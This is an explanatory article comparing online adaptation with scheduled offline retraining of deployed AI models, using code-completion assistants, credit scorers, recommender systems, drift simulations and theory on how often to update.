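# Online adaptation or periodic offline recalibration: when a deployed AI policy should keep learning

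## Two ways to keep a deployed AI policy current

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to turn what it observes into actions or outputs. In most current systems the rule is a trained model, such as a language model that proposes the next line of code or a scoring model that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay. A policy is deployed once it starts making real decisions in its intended setting. Its developers then have two ways to keep it current. With online adaptation, the policy changes in use, from live feedback, without waiting for a scheduled release. With offline recalibration, the developers refit or retrain the policy on collected data away from users, test the result and release it as a new version, which stays fixed until the next release.

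Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue in *Position* that deployed systems should never stop learning, describe the difference using notation from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains policies by reward. A policy π maps the system's summary of its past to a probability distribution over actions, and a learning rule σ maps the whole history of observations and actions to a distribution over policies. The system settles permanently on one policy if the step size of σ (how far one update moves the model's parameters) shrinks to zero, but never settles if the step size stays above zero. The usual practice, which Behdin and colleagues call "train-then-fix", is to run σ before deployment, stop it, and run it again only when performance has fallen below what people will accept. They grant that periodic retraining is also a legitimate learning rule, but they object to relying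 on an engineer outside the system to trigger the update instead of having the system do it.

Both loops are needed mainly because of drift, a change over time in the inputs that reach a policy or in which outputs are right for them. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two kinds for credit scorecards, which add up points for an applicant's attributes to estimate the probability of default. The mix of applicants may shift away from the one in the development data, or it may stay the same while the risk that goes with given attributes changes, so that an applicant who looks just like last year's is now more likely to default. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), a simulation study of retraining schedules, uses "concept drift" only for the second kind, a change in P(y | x), the probability of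 outcome y given inputs x. It can come abruptly (a fraud pattern changes overnight), gradually (tastes move over weeks) or in cycles (weekdays and weekends).

Input drift does not always make a model less accurate. In one card-fraud dataset, Dasari found that 190 of 428 input features had shifted, yet the accuracy of a model trained on the earlier data did not consistently fall.

### Feedback in seconds, feedback in months

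How soon a developer can learn that a policy has gone wrong varies enormously. Two systems stand near the ends of the range.

The first is a code-completion model. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion; the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, and acceptances and rejections supply its reward. Their simplified version of that reward is easy to follow. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They score an accepted suggestion 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

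0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. Below that point, silence scores better. The evidence arrives almost at once. In RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, which sets up a similar loop with an open-source coding assistant, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab.

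The second system is a loan scorer. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5% over the next 12 months. The lender can't check whether about five of them defaulted until the 12 months are over, so nobody can measure the scorer's accuracy on those customers before then. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand pointed out that lenders replace their scoring rules every few months because the population of customers drifts. In his example, though, the lender would not have an unbiased sample of 5,000 customers with known outcomes until two years after accepting the last of them. A lender could therefore replace its rule several times before the loans made under the first one had shown their results.

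Looking early does not solve this, because a loan that has not defaulted yet looks the same as a loan that never will. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on mortgage records that counted every loan that had not yet defaulted as good. These classifiers predicted default rates that were too low for the six most recent years of lending, with a median error of 59–66%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats outcomes that never arrive as a separate defect from delay. The lender gets no outcome for applicants whom the model turned down, so the records cover only approved applicants.

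### The two loops

In the online loop, the code-completion model shows a suggestion or holds it back, and the editor records what the programmer does. A training step then adjusts the model to make rewarded outputs more likely and penalized outputs less likely. The adjusted model answers the next requests, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version, nobody examines the model between the adjustment and its next use.

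The offline loop has more stages, as the loan scorer shows. While the current version (the incumbent) keeps scoring applicants, the lender collects outcomes from past loans. Its developers fit a new version, the candidate, to those records and test it, usually against the incumbent and on loans not used in the fitting. A test that the candidate must pass before it can replace the incumbent is called a gate. If the candidate passes, the lender releases it, monitors it, and returns to the earlier version if the new one turns out worse, which is called rollback. These steps take time, and customers stay with the old policy until the release. Dasari's simulations model this wait as a training period plus a deployment delay, during which the stale model keeps making every prediction.

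Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will soon expect lenders to follow most of these stages. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, lists changes to a model's parameters among the events that should prompt a review by people independent of the developers. It also calls for tests in the production environment, monitoring that covers drift, and keeping a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback.

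A product that gets quick feedback can still use the offline loop. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant also suggests a programmer's next edit, trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each new model offline, with its own staff, and in experiments that compare versions on live users. General-purpose language models have mostly followed the offline loop as well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes their life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with user feedback going into the next version. It contrasts this with a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning while in use, so that by month six its weights differ from those the evaluators tested.

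In statistics, "recalibration" also has the narrower meaning of correcting predicted probabilities. Suppose that eight of the 100 customers default instead of five. A statistician could recalibrate the scorer by raising its probabilities until they average about 8%, which can leave the ranking of applicants unchanged. Retraining can change which attributes count, and so reorder the applicants. "Offline recalibration" covers both. The word "recalibration" alone does not imply a pause for testing, since bank supervisors also use it for models that recalibrate dynamically, refitting themselves as data come in.

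### How often, and tested or not

How often a deployed policy changes is a separate decision from whether anyone tests each change before it reaches users. Even frequent online updates can be tested first. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on responses from live users and releases a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) as often as every five hours. Each checkpoint must first go through a set of evaluations that look for regressions. Conversely, a team can refit its model offline, and infrequently, without ever checking whether the new version is better than the old one.

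| | Each change tested before use | No test of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Composer: Jackson and colleagues run every checkpoint through evaluation suites, then release it, up to several times a day | A classifier that adjusts its parameters after every labelled example, as in one arm of Dasari's simulations |
| Slow | A lender that refits its scorecard and has independent reviewers examine it before release, as OSFI expects | A team that refits at fixed intervals and swaps in the new model as soon as it is ready, like the periodic policy in Dasari's simulations |

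The two decisions are separate but linked by time. Five hours is enough to run an automated evaluation suite but far too short to see whether new loans default. A lender can quickly test a policy on old loans with known outcomes, but if the population has drifted, the relevant borrowers are the recent ones, whose outcomes are the least complete.

Testing every change also costs money. When the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) set out rules on model risk for British banks, some respondents objected that automatically rerunning performance tests for models with dynamic calibration would take a lot of computation and might be impractical for some, such as algorithmic trading models. The regulator merged its separate clause on these models into a general one on model changes, but it kept the concern that a series of small recalibrations, each too minor to matter, can add up to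 a material change that nobody has tested. This concern applies to the right-hand column of the table, especially the top cell, where small changes are most frequent.

Some systems don't fit the table well. The ride-hailing company Lyft used a matching algorithm that kept updating its estimates from live rides after launch. Behdin and colleagues report that, before the global rollout, Lyft ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live service to measure the effect of each. These experiments tested the learning procedure but could not test every set of estimates it would later produce, so a pass is evidence about later versions only if later conditions resemble those during the experiments.

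### What an update may touch

Updates also differ in how much of the policy they can change. The smallest kind changes only an output threshold. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot passed its suggestions through a separate filter, a small statistical model with 11 inputs, and showed nothing when the filter's score fell below 15%. Adjusting that threshold changes which suggestions programmers see without changing the model that writes them. Jackson and colleagues considered a similar filter for Tab but chose to retrain the model to produce fewer bad suggestions.

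A deployed system can also store what it learns in a memory or a written rule. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that most agents built on large language models run with fixed parameters, so its agent learns outside the model. It retrieves a relevant skill from an external library, carries it out, and rewrites the library based on the result. Whether this counts as changing the policy depends on the definition. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights, the model's internal parameters. But if a policy is the rule that turns observations into outputs, a change to the system's notes that alters its behavior also changes its policy. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ stands for the weights and c for the context, the text supplied to the model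 along with its task. This notation allows experience to change the policy through either one.

Adding a small trained module is a larger intervention. Developers attach a modest number of new parameters, called an adapter, to a model and train only those, leaving the model's own weights frozen. Mirtaheri and colleagues did this with a language model of about nine billion parameters and compared it with keeping past attempts in the context. Text in the context needs no training and is ready for the next task, but space is limited, old and new experience have to share it, and the model has to process the extra text every time. Trained parameters take up no context, but updating them takes more resources, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another.

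The most extensive updates can change all the weights, as each Composer release does. Researchers often use this option too. Of the eight methods that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares, four retrain the full model, two edit only text, and two change a small part of the model's parameters. One of the last two discards its change after every input.

This scale ranks updates by how much they are free to alter, which is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. Raising Copilot's threshold from 15% to 100% would have suppressed practically every suggestion by changing a single number, while a cautious update to all the weights might leave nearly every output as it was. The scale is a better guide to how easily a person can inspect an update. Anyone can read a threshold or a written rule, but changed weights can't be read in the same way, so the developer has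 to find out what changed by testing.

A team that runs a code-completion model and a lender that runs a loan scorer therefore both have to ask which losses each update loop avoids and which it adds, but they have very different evidence for answering.

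## What a frozen policy loses as the world changes

Behdin and colleagues argue that for a large class of deployed systems, no fixed policy can be the best choice, however well trained. In this class, which they call "measurable deployment," the system can't represent or can't find an optimal policy, but it still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing. If they are right, every frozen policy in the class gives up some performance, though how much has to be measured.

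### The argument for never-ending learning

Abel and colleagues (2023) consider the policies a system could adopt, a learning rule that searches among them, and a measure of performance. By their definition, a problem calls for continual learning if the systems that perform best never settle on one policy. Whether a problem meets this definition depends on the system as well as the world, since a larger model might contain a policy good enough to settle on.

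The world is usually too complex for a deployed system to represent exactly. Checkers is an exception. Schaeffer and colleagues solved the game in 2007, and further learning can't improve their engine's results. A code-completion model, however, has a limited number of parameters and meets an endless variety of code, so it has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on the code that programmers are writing now. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Sutton, Koop and Silver in which a learner that kept tracking its recent experience beat one that converged, even though the environment never changed. Seeing only part of the environment's state was enough to give the tracking learner an advantage.

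The second premise is that a trustworthy reward remains available after deployment. The third is that the world keeps changing, in four ways:

- The policy's own actions change it. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like.
- Outside forces change it, such as seasons, market shifts and wear in machinery.
- The goals change, because regulators or managers want something new.
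- Situations arise that no finite training set contained, including rare disasters that a system may treat as impossible.

Behdin and colleagues draw a frozen policy's performance as a sawtooth that falls from the day of release, rises with retraining and then falls again, while a continual learner stays near the top throughout. The drawing illustrates their assumptions and has no data behind it, but they also ran a small experiment. A simulated controller had to swing a rod upright while rust built up at the joint, so the task took more and more force. One controller kept learning for 250,000 steps, and the researchers saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the saved copies without updates. The later copies did as well as the learner when the joint was clean but fell behind when it was rusting. The reward was calculated exactly at every step from the rod's angle, its speed and the force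 applied, which is better feedback than any deployed system gets.

### How well the replies hold up

Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that companies already retrain their systems by arguing that a schedule set by people restricts the system to what people know. But a lender that refits its scorecard every quarter forever also never settles on one policy, so their definition gives no reason to prefer online adaptation to offline recalibration. They are more cautious in their checklist for practitioners, where they say that freezing gives up performance only if the system gets continuing feedback, its performance falls without intervention, and periodic retraining is "costly, slow, or insufficient". Establishing the last condition requires evidence about the particular system.

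Of the four kinds of change, drift from outside forces best supports the conclusion. When goals change, a continual learner keeps getting better at the old goal until someone changes the reward. A system can learn from a rare disaster only after it has happened, which helps little if the first disaster is the one that most needs to be avoided.

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on usable reward. A failing sensor can report misleading values and corrupt what the system learns from them. If rewards are late, they think the system may still learn from differences in value between the situations it meets, but if reward is absent, "there is nothing to learn from". Their argument therefore can't apply to the loan scorer's most recent customers for at least a year, or ever to the applicants it rejected. They also list click-through rates, revenue and acceptance of suggestions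 as reliable feedback that many companies waste. A company can log clicks reliably, but they don't defend the further claim that a click is reliable evidence of a good recommendation.

Behdin and colleagues' weakest reply is to the safety objection, which holds that testers can examine a fixed policy thoroughly and catalogue its failures before anyone depends on it. They answer that a fixed policy in a changing world either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, that both carry risks, and that a large literature on safe reinforcement learning treats adaptation as part of safety. This rebuts the claim that freezing a policy removes the risk. But the objection concerns harmful updates, which leave a policy performing worse than the version it replaced, and the decay of old versions is no evidence about how often new ones are harmful. The human intervention they count as a risk also gives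 somebody a chance to test the candidate. They also advise practitioners to keep a fallback policy in case the learner goes wrong, and the natural fallback is an earlier, frozen version.

### How much accuracy freezing costs in simulation

Dasari measured the loss in 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a model predicts a label for each example in a stream. After each prediction, the true label arrives and a retraining rule determines whether to use one of a limited number of retrains. The synthetic streams have 10,000 examples, with drift starting at example 5,000. The drift is abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 steps) or recurring (the old and new patterns alternate every 1,000 steps). Longer streams of 50,000 examples come from two sets of real records: LUFlow, which labels network traffic as benign or malicious, and loans from the American company LendingClub. The limit is 5, 10 or 20 retrains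 per stream. The delay before a retrained model takes effect ranges from 11 to 520 steps in the main experiments and reaches 2,050 in a stress test.

Each rule ran in two modes. In the static mode, the model stayed frozen between retrains. In the incremental mode, it also adjusted its parameters slightly after every labelled example, which is online adaptation in close to its purest form. The table shows average accuracy after the drift began.

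| Data | Frozen, never retrained | Frozen, retrained on a schedule | Updated after every example, never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.505 | 0.658 | 0.774 |
| Network intrusion (LUFlow) | 0.287 | 0.844 | 0.960 |
| Loans (LendingClub) | 0.489 | 0.704 | 0.715 |

Never updating is the worst choice here. Scheduled retraining closes 57% of the gap between the first column and the last on the synthetic data, 83% on network intrusion and 95% on loans. The remaining difference on loans is 1.1 percentage points, less than the spread between runs of the same kind, so the two approaches are practically tied there. On the other data, the remaining gap depends partly on the retraining budget. With 5 retrains in 10,000 steps, a frozen model can be 2,000 steps old before its replacement starts training, and more frequent retraining would presumably do better.

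After the drift, the old intrusion model's accuracy was 0.287, much worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Dasari built these streams by joining records from contrasting periods and imposing the three drift patterns on them. The results therefore show what severe drift does, but are weak evidence of how fast an ordinary intrusion detector loses accuracy.

Once the model was learning from every example, full retrains added almost nothing. Dasari decided in advance to call a difference practically significant only if it exceeded two percentage points and was large relative to its variation. None of the 54 comparisons in the incremental mode met this standard, compared with 44 of 54 in the static mode. On the loan data, adding scheduled retraining to incremental updates lowered accuracy from 0.715 to 0.702, because retraining on a small buffer of recent examples discards what the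 model had learned from older ones.

### Why the calendar beat the drift detectors

Dasari's static mode offers a rough test of whether a system should time its own updates, because two of its three retraining rules depend on the model's errors. One retrains when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passes a threshold. The other uses ADWIN ("adaptive windowing"), a standard drift detector that keeps a window of recent errors and reports drift if the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. The third rule retrains at equal intervals.

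| Retraining rule, synthetic data, frozen model | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The schedule does not measure drift, yet it outperforms the detectors by 9 to 16 points on the two kinds of drift they might seem best suited to. Both detectors do worse because they use the budget poorly, in opposite ways.

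The error threshold spends too early. Before the drift, the model's normal error rate was 23.8%, and Dasari's tuning set the threshold at 27%. That looks like a sensible margin, but an average over 200 predictions is noisy. Its standard deviation is roughly

√(0.238 × 0.762 / 200) ≈ 0.03,

or three percentage points, so the threshold sits only about one standard deviation above normal. By chance alone, around one window in seven will cross it. When retrained models took effect quickly, the rule spent its entire budget before the drift began, an average of 11.7 retrains, and had none left afterwards. A longer delay rescued it by accident. The simulator allows only one retrain at a time, so a slow pipeline blocked many of the false alarms and left some budget for the real change. Accuracy under abrupt drift went up from 0.493 to 0.717.

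ADWIN uses too little of its budget. A simplified version of its test splits a window of 500 errors into two halves of n = 250 and compares their averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random variation, the probability that noise alone makes the averages differ by ε or more is at most 2exp(−nε²). Dasari set the tolerance for false alarms at 0.002, which gives ε ≈ 0.17, so the error rate has to jump by about 17 points between one half and the next. Abrupt drift raised it by more than that, from about 24% to about 50%. Gradual drift spread the same rise over 1,000 steps, so neighboring halves differed by only six or seven points. The rule used just 30% of its budget under gradual drift because the model's performance declined too slowly.

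Recurring drift reverses the ranking. Detector-triggered retraining scored higher than scheduled retraining, since a detector can fire soon after each switch while a schedule matches the switches only by luck, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Delay also affects schedules. If a retrain takes 520 steps to reach users and retrains are scheduled every 500, every other one is skipped, and only about 10 of a budgeted 20 happen. Under abrupt and gradual drift, this lowered accuracy by less than one point.

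The comparison somewhat favors scheduled retraining. Dasari tuned the detectors only on abrupt drift, and under a hard cap, every false alarm uses up one of a limited number of retrains. A company that could retrain more often would suffer less from false alarms. The detectors are also simple rules, far from the learned judgment about when to update that Behdin and colleagues have in mind. Still, letting a system choose when to retrain is not automatically better than following a fixed schedule.

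### Instant labels, and drift that does no harm

Two features of Dasari's simulations limit what the main comparison can show. The model is linear, and one small correction per example suits a linear model very well, but a large neural network may respond quite differently. More importantly, every label is correct and arrives right after the prediction. In the loan streams, the model scores an application and immediately learns whether the borrower defaulted, while a real lender waits a year or more to find out. A real lender using this method therefore could not reach the 0.715 reported for incremental updating on loans, and the result doesn't show how updating performs when labels are wrong. Dasari names delayed labels as a priority for further work and expects them to hurt the error-based triggers as well.

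Dasari also chose the data for its drift. Each of five real datasets had to pass three checks: a model could learn the task, the data shifted over time, and the shift made a deployed model worse in at least three separately constructed streams. Three datasets failed. The wind-farm records had enough positive cases only in years too close together to give independent contrasts. The pump-sensor task was so easy that accuracy stayed above 99.97% before and after the drift, which left no room for one rule to beat another. In the card-fraud dataset, the shifted inputs had not consistently lowered accuracy.

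The fraud result is less strange than it sounds. A model's overall error rate is an average,

error = Σ p(x) · e(x),

where p(x) is the share of cases with inputs x and e(x) is the model's error rate on such cases. If the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, input drift changes only p(x). The total rises if cases move towards inputs the model handles badly, stays put if the model handles old and new inputs equally well, and falls if the new mix is easier. Features the model barely uses can shift as far as they like. An alarm on the inputs alone would have ordered retraining on the fraud data for no clear benefit. Watching the errors didn't help there either. Only 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, which made the errors so volatile that ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

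Because of the screening, the simulations show how much a frozen model loses when drift is known to hurt it, but not how often drift hurts it.

### Staleness measured in production

Companies that rank advertisements and recommendations have better evidence on that point, because they get clicks within seconds and have measured how models decay on their own traffic. An early and much-cited case is *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the recommendation system of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The researchers replayed two days of ad clicks from a public dataset and varied how often the serving model received newly trained parameters. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates, and 79.80%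 with half-hourly updates. Updating every five hours therefore gave most of the benefit, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added almost nothing. In a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, AUC improved far more, by 14–18% on each of seven days, so the public data are a poor guide to how much fresh parameters help elsewhere.

Even Monolith was only partly online. Most of a model like this consists of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual users and items. ByteDance sent updated embeddings to the serving machines every few minutes but refreshed the rest of the network once a day, because its weights changed more slowly.

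At this scale, some of the staleness comes from the time it takes to copy parameters between machines. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. Copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model across a fast data-center network takes over 26 minutes, so the copy is out of date before it arrives. They instead trained small corrections on the serving machines, which improved accuracy by 0.04–0.24% over systems that transmit only the changed parameters. These gains are small, but Yu and colleagues cite industry estimates that a drop of 0.1% can cost millions in revenue.

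The clearest recent measurement of daily decay comes from an advertising system that handles about 100,000 requests a second. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and tested it zero to four days after its last training data, while still giving it up-to-date records of each user's activity. They measured its advantage over the production system as the relative reduction in normalized entropy, which reflects how far predicted click probabilities miss the observed clicks. That advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The new design had improved on its predecessor by 0.81%, so about 16 days without retraining would erase the gain if the decline continued at the same rate. A single day's loss, however, is smaller than the 0.1% that counts as statistically significant on their main test set. They chose to fine-tune the model every day,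 which keeps it one to two days behind. The gain at zero gap suggested to them that faster updates might help further.

A frozen model can still receive fresh inputs, which may meet some of the apparent need for constant learning. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of stale inputs and stale weights separately at the Russian technology company Yandex. Their system stores a numerical summary of each user's history and combines it with recent events when it ranks ads. Using summaries that were five days old reduced the model's gain over the existing ranker by 0.38 points. Using a model that was six months old reduced it by 3.40 points, a large loss given that the deployed design's total gain on search ads was 11.7 points. Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than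 refreshing the summaries, but they compare a six-month delay with a five-day one. Per day of age, the loss was about 0.08 points for the summaries and 0.02 for the model, so the summaries went stale roughly four times as fast. Their conclusion applies to a company that would otherwise leave a model unchanged for six months, and doesn't support retraining every hour. The *TransX Technical Report* (2026) adds that stale behavior records gradually hurt a live recommender, with a larger effect on clicks within the current session.

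All these systems predict clicks. Purchases are a harder test because the true label takes days to form. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, used sampled logs from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, to predict how much a customer would spend in the week after clicking an ad. One model updated daily but used only complete seven-day totals. A second updated at every purchase, using the amount the customer had spent so far. The second model ranked clicks better, with an AUC of 0.8165 against 0.8055.

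That is good evidence that online learning doesn't need complete labels. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, while an advertising system uses the predicted amount as a factor in its bid, so the size of the prediction matters too. Immediate purchases make up about 40% of final spending, and the share passes 60% only after a day, so a model trained on early totals will predict amounts that are much too low. Li and colleagues therefore correct the early totals before training on them.

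*Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes a way to use early labels without keeping their errors. The base model is trained only on outcomes that have had time to mature. Each day the system copies it, trains the copy on recent examples with estimated outcomes, serves it unchanged for one day and then deletes it. Bad estimates can therefore affect that day's predictions but not the base model.

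Reports of successful online systems are weaker evidence for frequent updates than they seem if nobody has isolated the effect of update speed. Yandex's music recommender updates its production weights every ten minutes, and in a live test it raised the number of active users by 4.53%. But according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), that test also replaced a chain of older models with one new model, so the gain can't be credited to the ten-minute updates. Fresh data can also make a model worse. *Trinity* (2026), a paper on recommendations for new users, warns that these users' behavior is so volatile that training on some days' data can degrade live performance. The system's developers still train a new model on the latest data, but they deploy it only if it ranks items better overall and its predicted click rates are about as accurate as the current model's.

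## How often a policy needs to be updated

The best interval between updates depends on how fast a policy goes stale, what it costs to test a new version, and how often a bad version gets through anyway. An illustrative model shows how these combine. Suppose the loss from staleness grows by d with each day of a policy's age, so that a day-old policy loses d per day and a ten-day-old policy loses 10d. If the team updates every h days, the policy is h/2 days old on average and staleness costs dh/2 per day. Each update costs v to test. With probability p, a harmful update slips through and does damage L before the team reverses it. The daily cost is then

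dh/2 + (v + pL)/h,

which is lowest at

h = √(2(v + pL)/d).

If a policy ages slowly and needs expensive tests, with d = 0.1 and v + pL = 8 (both in thousands of dollars), the best interval between updates is √160, or about 13 days. If a policy ages quickly and has cheap automated tests, with d = 10 and v + pL = 0.2, the best interval is 0.2 days, or about five hours.

Because of the square root, a team that overestimates d by a factor of four will update twice as often as it should, but its daily cost will be only 25% above the minimum. This tolerance for error helps because some of the inputs are hard to estimate. A team can read v off its bills and estimate d by freezing a copy of the model and measuring its decline, but it learns about p and L mostly from its own failures. The gate's decision rule also has a large effect on p. In a worked example in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise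 Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), a clearly worse candidate passes 56% of the time if the rule blocks only proven harm, and less than 0.1% of the time if the rule requires evidence that the candidate is not worse.

### Drift that comes in jumps

The model assumes that staleness builds up steadily. That roughly fits the advertising system that Ploshkin and colleagues measured, but not a fraud pattern that changes overnight. Updates before the change have no staleness to remove, and every hour between the change and the next update is expensive.

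*Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues, 2025) derives the best training policy for this case. In the paper's setup, the world passes through a series of stable states of random length. At each change, the model's loss jumps, then falls as the developer trains on data from the new state. The developer has a limited average budget for training and must decide when in each state to spend it.

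How often a policy needs to be updated depends on how much longer a state will probably last, given how long it has already lasted. If the expected remaining time shrinks as the state gets older, as it does with seasons, the best fixed plan is to train at full speed right after the change and then stop. Beytur and colleagues prove that this plan is optimal only under that condition. Suppose instead that most new fraud patterns disappear within days but a few persist for a year. A pattern that has survived a month is then likely to last much longer, so later training can still be worthwhile. A developer who trains hard at every change wastes much of the budget on patterns that are about to disappear. Two systems with the same average rate of change can therefore need different schedules, so a single value of d is not enough to choose one.

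They also assume that data from the new state is available immediately, which rules out the loan scorer.

### Twenty updates for a million steps

Freezing a policy leads to extra errors even when the world doesn't change, because a model trained on more data is usually better. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, ask how few retrains are enough to avoid most of those errors. In their basic setting, a model makes one prediction at each of T steps and then sees the right answer. The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and some rule the model can represent gets all of them right. The learning curve gives the expected error of a model trained on t examples, which never rises as t grows.

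Sima and colleagues prove that retraining only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on produces at most twice the total loss of retraining at every step. The proof compares each stretch between retrainings with the stretch before it. Between steps 1,024 and 2,048, the model is frozen and errs at the rate of a model trained on 1,024 examples. Between steps 512 and 1,024, a learner that retrained at every step had at most 1,024 examples, so its error rate was at least as high. The later stretch is twice as long, so the frozen model loses at most twice as much on it as that learner lost on the earlier one. Adding up all the stretches gives the result.

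Over a million steps, the doubling schedule has 20 updates, the last at step 524,288, so the final version stays in use for almost half of the period. The factor of two is a worst case. If the error falls exactly as 1/√t, the schedule loses only about 20% more than constant retraining.

Sima and colleagues count every retrain equally, however much data it uses. This simplification matters little here. Even if each retrain starts from scratch on all the data so far, the 20 training sets total only about a million examples, because each is twice the size of the one before.

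Some working systems already use this rule. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) describes software that selects which database rows to pass to an expensive language model. It refits its probability estimates only when its labelled sample has at least doubled since the last refit. This schedule has a weakness, because the gaps between refits keep growing. *The Challenger* (2025), which studies when a new source of data justifies switching models, finds that geometric spacing needs far fewer retrains than even spacing, but the loss from switching at the wrong moment shrinks more slowly.

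#### Even fewer updates, at a price

Even fewer updates can be enough if the learning curve follows a power law, as researchers often see in practice. If error falls as 1/t^α with α below 1, the required number of updates grows only as log log T. For α = 1/2, four updates are enough for a million steps, and five for a trillion. Sima and colleagues space the updates so that their upper bound on the loss is the same for every interval, which puts the four updates at about steps 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000.

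"Enough" means that the loss stays within a constant factor of the loss from retraining at every step, and the size of that factor can matter. If the error is exactly 1/√t, those four updates lead to about 2.3 times the loss of retraining at every step, compared with 1.2 times for the 20 updates of the doubling schedule. In a test on handwritten digits, a network on the sparse schedule made three to four times as many mistakes over 10,000 steps as one that updated after every example. Part of that difference may come from the amount of training, since the constantly updated network took 10,000 small training steps and the other took only about 60, based on the published settings. Whatever the cause, a company that loses money on every error might not consider a factor of three close to optimal.

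The sparser schedule also depends on knowing the shape of the curve. Sima and colleagues give a method that estimates an unknown α from the model's errors, but they prove that this can't work in general. If the curve alternates between two different power laws, a schedule with far fewer than log T updates can lose many times more than constant retraining, and the ratio grows with T. With only two updates, no rule that relies on observed errors can be close to optimal in every setting unless it also uses information about the kind of model being trained. Doubling works without this knowledge, as long as the curve doesn't rise.

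#### What drift does to the savings

Drift breaks the assumption that old data stays useful. For abrupt changes, Sima and colleagues give an algorithm that tracks errors since the last update. When the errors exceed the limit set by the learning curve, the algorithm discards the older data and restarts the schedule. Up to logarithmic factors, its guarantee is as good as if the changes had been known in advance.

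Gradual drift requires more updates. If the probability of any event under the data distribution can change by at most γ in one step, the algorithm needs about Tγ^(1/3) updates, or one every γ^(−1/3) steps. When γ is one in a million, that means an update every 100 steps, or about 10,000 updates over a million steps instead of 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of updates is proportional to time, as it is in the square-root rule, and drift has to be eight times slower to halve the update frequency.

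It is unknown whether 10,000 updates are necessary. The best possible total loss under constant updating is between Tγ^(1/2) and Tγ^(1/3), and the algorithm is guaranteed to achieve only the higher figure.

### When the policy decides what it learns

In these results, the model's predictions don't affect which examples arrive. But a deployed policy often influences its own data, as the loan scorer does by turning applicants down. Theorists study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the one it picked. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best choice.

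If the world is stable, a few updates can also be enough for a learner that sees a description of each option before choosing. In *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, Yu and Oh (2026) present algorithms for this setting that achieve close to the lowest possible regret while learning from rewards only about log log T times over T rounds. Between updates, the learner records which kinds of options it has tried and uses that record to decide what to explore next. The system's behavior therefore keeps adapting to what it has seen, while the expensive retraining on feedback, with any checks by people, happens rarely. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) points out that such results usually assume the learner can store unlimited information between updates, so a system with little storage may need more updates.

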